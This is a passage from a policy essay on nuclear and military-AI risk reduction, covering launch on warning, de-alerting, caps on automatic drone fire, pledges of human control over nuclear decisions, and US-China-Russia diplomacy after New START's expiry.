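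How much retaliatory force a country loses by giving up launch on warning depends on the rest of its arsenal. Suppose a country has 400 single-warhead missiles in silos and 720 warheads on submarines at sea. If it launches on warning, it can retaliate with 1,120 warheads. If it waits and loses 90% of the silo missiles, it has 760. It is hard to imagine an attacker who would accept 760 nuclear explosions but not 1,120. A country with only the silo missiles would be left with 40 warheads, so it has a much stronger reason to keep the option of launching on warning.

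Supporters of launch on warning also value the uncertainty it creates for an attacker, which dropping the option would reduce. A president could preserve some of that uncertainty by changing the plans and rehearsals without announcing it. But a secret change wouldn't reassure anyone abroad, and the next president could reverse it just as quietly.

### Taking missiles off alert

De-alerting makes missiles physically unable to launch for hours or days. Crews can lock a safety switch in the silo, pile earth on its lid or remove the warhead. Since 1998, India has sponsored a UN resolution that warns of hair-trigger alerts, and still argues for de-alerting, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

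The United States and the Soviet Union took missiles off alert in 1991 without a treaty. President George H. W. Bush stood down the bombers and 450 Minuteman II missiles in September, and Mikhail Gorbachev answered within days by taking about 500 Soviet missiles off alert. The United States gave up fairly little, since the Minuteman IIs were already due for retirement.

Critics of de-alerting worry that a crisis could set off a race to restore alert. Each side might fear that the other had already started, and the side that finished first might be tempted to attack. The danger depends partly on how many warheads each missile carries. Suppose each side has 400 silo missiles off alert and can restore 50 a day. If one side starts three days before the other notices, it will have 150 missiles ready by then. If each missile carries one warhead and the attacker needs two warheads per silo, it can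 attack only 75 of the other side's 400 silos. With three warheads per missile it can attack 225, and with ten it can attack them all.

If inspectors noticed within three hours that one side was making its missiles ready to launch again, that side's head start would shrink to about six missiles. Submarines at sea would make a race to re-arm much less worthwhile, because they could still retaliate against the winner. If crews moved all the warheads to four depots, an enemy could destroy them with a handful of weapons, so it is safer to leave each warhead in its silo and block the launch another way, such as by piling earth on the silo lid, which satellites can see.

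De-alerting looks reasonable for the silo missiles of the United States and Russia, because both countries have other nuclear forces to fall back on. It is riskier for a country that keeps nearly all its nuclear forces on land in known places.

### Separate command systems

A country's leaders would be less likely to mistake a conventional attack for preparation for a nuclear strike if their nuclear and conventional forces had separate command systems. The most jam-resistant American communications satellites carry both nuclear orders and ordinary battlefield messages, and the US Space Force plans to replace them with separate satellites for each purpose. An attack on the battlefield satellites would then leave the president's link to the nuclear forces intact.

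However, sharing may also protect the satellites, since an enemy has reason to hesitate before attacking one that carries nuclear orders. Nobody has good estimates of these risks, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose separation raises the chance that an enemy attacks the battlefield satellites in a conventional war from 20% to 60%, but cuts the chance that such an attack leads to nuclear use from 5% to 1%. The overall risk of nuclear use from such attacks then falls from 1% to 0.6%. If the chance that an attack leads to nuclear use falls only to 2%, the overall risk rises to 1.2%.

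Separation is expensive and leaves fewer backup routes for a launch order. Opponents can also only partly verify it, because they can count satellites but can't read encrypted messages. China could reduce the same danger by keeping nuclear and conventional versions of its missiles at separate bases, but this would show an attacker which bases to hit and which to avoid.

### A cap on automatic fire

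To prevent a flash war, a government could limit how many shots its weapons may fire before an officer has to approve more. Take the earlier example of two drone forces that each fire 1.5 shots for every shot they receive. If one side's software has to stop after 20 shots, the other side will fire 31 in all, counting the mistaken one, and then stop because it has no more incoming shots to answer. One side can therefore end the exchange without the other's agreement. With five seconds between replies, the side with the limit reaches it after about 35 seconds.

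In a real attack, capping software at 20 shots before an officer must approve more might lose the battle. The enemy would keep firing while the officer worked out what was happening, and an enemy that knew the cap could use up the shots with decoys first. A better rule would let software shoot down incoming missiles and drones without limit, as the Phalanx gun does, but require approval before it fired on ships, launchers or anything with a crew. This would keep most of the protection and prevent the automatic counterattacks that escalate a mistake.

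Commanders may still think that any pause favours a less careful enemy. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's military wants AI to decide and act faster than its adversaries. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) He also said there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Without such scenarios, officers can't estimate how likely a pause is to prevent a battle, though they can estimate the disadvantage it would cause during one.

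### Software that looks for mistakes

Armies mostly use AI to find targets sooner, but they could also build an AI program that looks for reasons to doubt a warning and never recommends a launch. It could compare a reported launch with the positions of known silos, the angle of the sun and the list of announced rocket tests.

In the earlier example of a severe crisis, the chance of attack after a single alarm was about 50%. Suppose the program flags 90% of false alarms as doubtful but also flags 5% of real attacks. With the same sensors, the chance of attack would then be about 90% after an unflagged alarm and about 5% after a flagged one.

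Engineers could train this program more easily than one that recognises attacks, because they have decades of data on false alarms, missile tests and space launches. But they have no recordings of a large attack, so they couldn't be sure that the program would wrongly doubt only 5% of real attacks. Doubting a real attack matters less if a government can wait for the explosions before retaliating. The program would need its own connection to the sensors, since two of the American false alarms started in shared equipment. Officials would also have to give the president the minutes it saved rather than use them to launch sooner.

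### What a promise of human control covers

Governments have found it easiest to promise that a person will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They disagree about how much else the promise should cover.

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made such a promise on 16 November 2024. UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), quotes it along with a broader British and French policy. The resolution is broader than both. It demands human control over the whole nuclear command system and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies on how they will ensure it.

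The newest promise to keep humans involved in military decisions is the least certain. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that President Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* in The Straits Times. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement.

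| Promise | What people must control | Nuclear warning software | Conventional targeting software |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and China, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Not covered | Not covered |
| Britain and France | Actions critical to informing and executing that decision | Probably covered | Not covered |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications | Largely covered | Not covered |
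| US and China, 2026, as Bessent described it | The launch of major military operations | Not clearly covered | Covers the start of an operation, perhaps not each target |

If warning software wrongly reported 200 missiles, a general passed this on, and the president ordered retaliation with two minutes to spare, the president would have fully kept the 2024 promise. The promise would also allow software to find and destroy an opponent's mobile launchers with conventional missiles, which could give the opponent a reason to launch on warning. The American attack on Iran, including the strike on the school in Minab, would also have met Bessent's standard, because people chose to begin the attack.

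The promise still has some value because it rules out a fully automatic "dead hand", and it requires almost no military sacrifice, since few officers want to give up the launch decision. Wider promises meet more resistance. The General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists six nuclear-armed states among the opponents (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea), along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. All the nuclear weapons states either opposed the resolution or abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from RSIS, a research school in Singapore. The resolution isn't binding, but it put the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, which began in September 2026.

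For conventional weapons, the United States launched a Political Declaration on military AI in 2023. Governments that endorse it promise to test their systems, train operators to recognise automation bias, and keep the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. An early draft included human control of nuclear decisions, but the final version left it out. Nearly 60 states had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, though not China or Russia. It is voluntary and has no inspections. American support for this kind of diplomacy also seems to have cooled. In November 2025 the United States and Russia opposed a broader UN resolution on military AI, which a General Assembly committee passed by 166 votes to 5, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

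Talks on a binding treaty have also stalled. At a November 2026 conference in Geneva, nearly 100 countries wanted to adopt binding rules on autonomous weapons quickly, but the United States, Israel and Russia objected, and the conference can act only by consensus. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reported that the delegates gave themselves two more years to draft proposals, which may turn out to be optional.

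Even a binding rule would be hard to enforce. In 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other. Neither could check the other's targeting computers, and crews could reload the old targets within minutes. Limits on automatic fire have the same weakness, because a government won't let a rival read its weapons software and could change it after an inspection. An opponent might detect a violation from the speed of return fire, since a drone that shoots back within half a second didn't wait for an officer. But by then the shooting has started, and a one-minute delay doesn't prove that a person considered whether to fire.

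Physical limits are easier to inspect. An inspector can count the rounds loaded on a drone, or check that a cable carries data out of a warning computer but not into it. But the inspector can't confirm that there is no second cable elsewhere.

### Distance between drones and a number to call

In a 2021 report for CNAS, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an international agreement on incidents between autonomous systems. They modelled it on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after collisions and near misses between their navies. The navies agreed to keep clear of each other's formations, not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at each other's ships, and to meet every year to discuss complaints. The agreement didn't limit how many ships either side could have, so neither side gave up much by signing it.

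A rule keeping the two sides' attack drones apart could give leaders minutes more to decide. If the drones had to stay nine kilometres apart, one flying at 30 metres a second would take five minutes to cross the gap, and each side could check the distance with its own radar. But drones couldn't then watch the other side from close up. In disputed waters, a government might also refuse to keep its distance because that could look like giving up its claim.

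The 1972 agreement reduced accidents but couldn't stop provocations. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. An agreement on drones, so far only a proposal, would have the added problem that a government could order an action and then blame its software for it.

The United States and China have agreed to set up a related "communication channel" for AI incidents, which the White House announced after the summit in September 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). On 10 November, Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported.

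The analysts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly expected the channel to deal with civilian accidents, such as an AI agent breaking into a foreign website or a runaway cyberattack shutting down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, said that both governments would first need to make their own companies report incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. They would probably also need technical staff.

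Even if the channel covered military systems, it would be too slow to stop drones that exchange ten volleys in 50 seconds. It could still help in the hours afterwards, when one government might want to admit, before the other retaliated, that its software had fired by mistake. But the other government would have to answer. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

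### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. This left the two largest arsenals without caps for the first time in more than half a century, according to the Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026).

The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* reports that Washington and Moscow still follow a range of Cold War measures to reduce nuclear risk. They have agreed to notify each other of missile launches, and each has a risk reduction centre that operates around the clock. On 11 September 2001 the United States used these centres to assure the Kremlin that its alert wasn't aimed at Russia. Such messages can prevent a false alarm if they reach the radar crews, but Norway's message to Russia in 1995 did not reach them.

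China has a launch notification agreement with Russia but not with the United States, although it voluntarily gave notice of two missile tests over the Pacific, in 2024 and 2026. An agreement among all three countries would be a modest, practical step. It would require almost no military sacrifice, and each government could check the notices against its own sensors.

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The text published by Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), doesn't mention AI or alert levels. It includes no reductions and no timetable for negotiations, as Lotz noted in *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* (2026). Xi also proposed a way for the three powers to communicate in a crisis, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic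 Summit*.

Kang writes that China still insists on deep American and Russian cuts before it will accept limits of its own. But the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that Xi's statement before the meeting left this condition out. The omission may mean that China is becoming more flexible, or only that Xi didn't want to spoil the summit.

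The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the United States, Russia and China could voluntarily observe New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which China is unlikely to reach anyway. Such a promise could break down without inspections. It also wouldn't limit the number of warheads on each missile, which probably matters more for decision time. An attacker that uses two warheads to destroy a missile in its silo comes out behind if the missile carries one warhead, but ahead if it carries three. Minuteman missiles now carry one warhead each and can carry up to three. If the United States loaded the extra warheads, its silos would become better targets, and a president would have more reason to launch before they were hit. Satellites can count silos but not the warheads inside a missile's nose cone. American and Russian inspectors last checked warhead numbers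 in early 2020.
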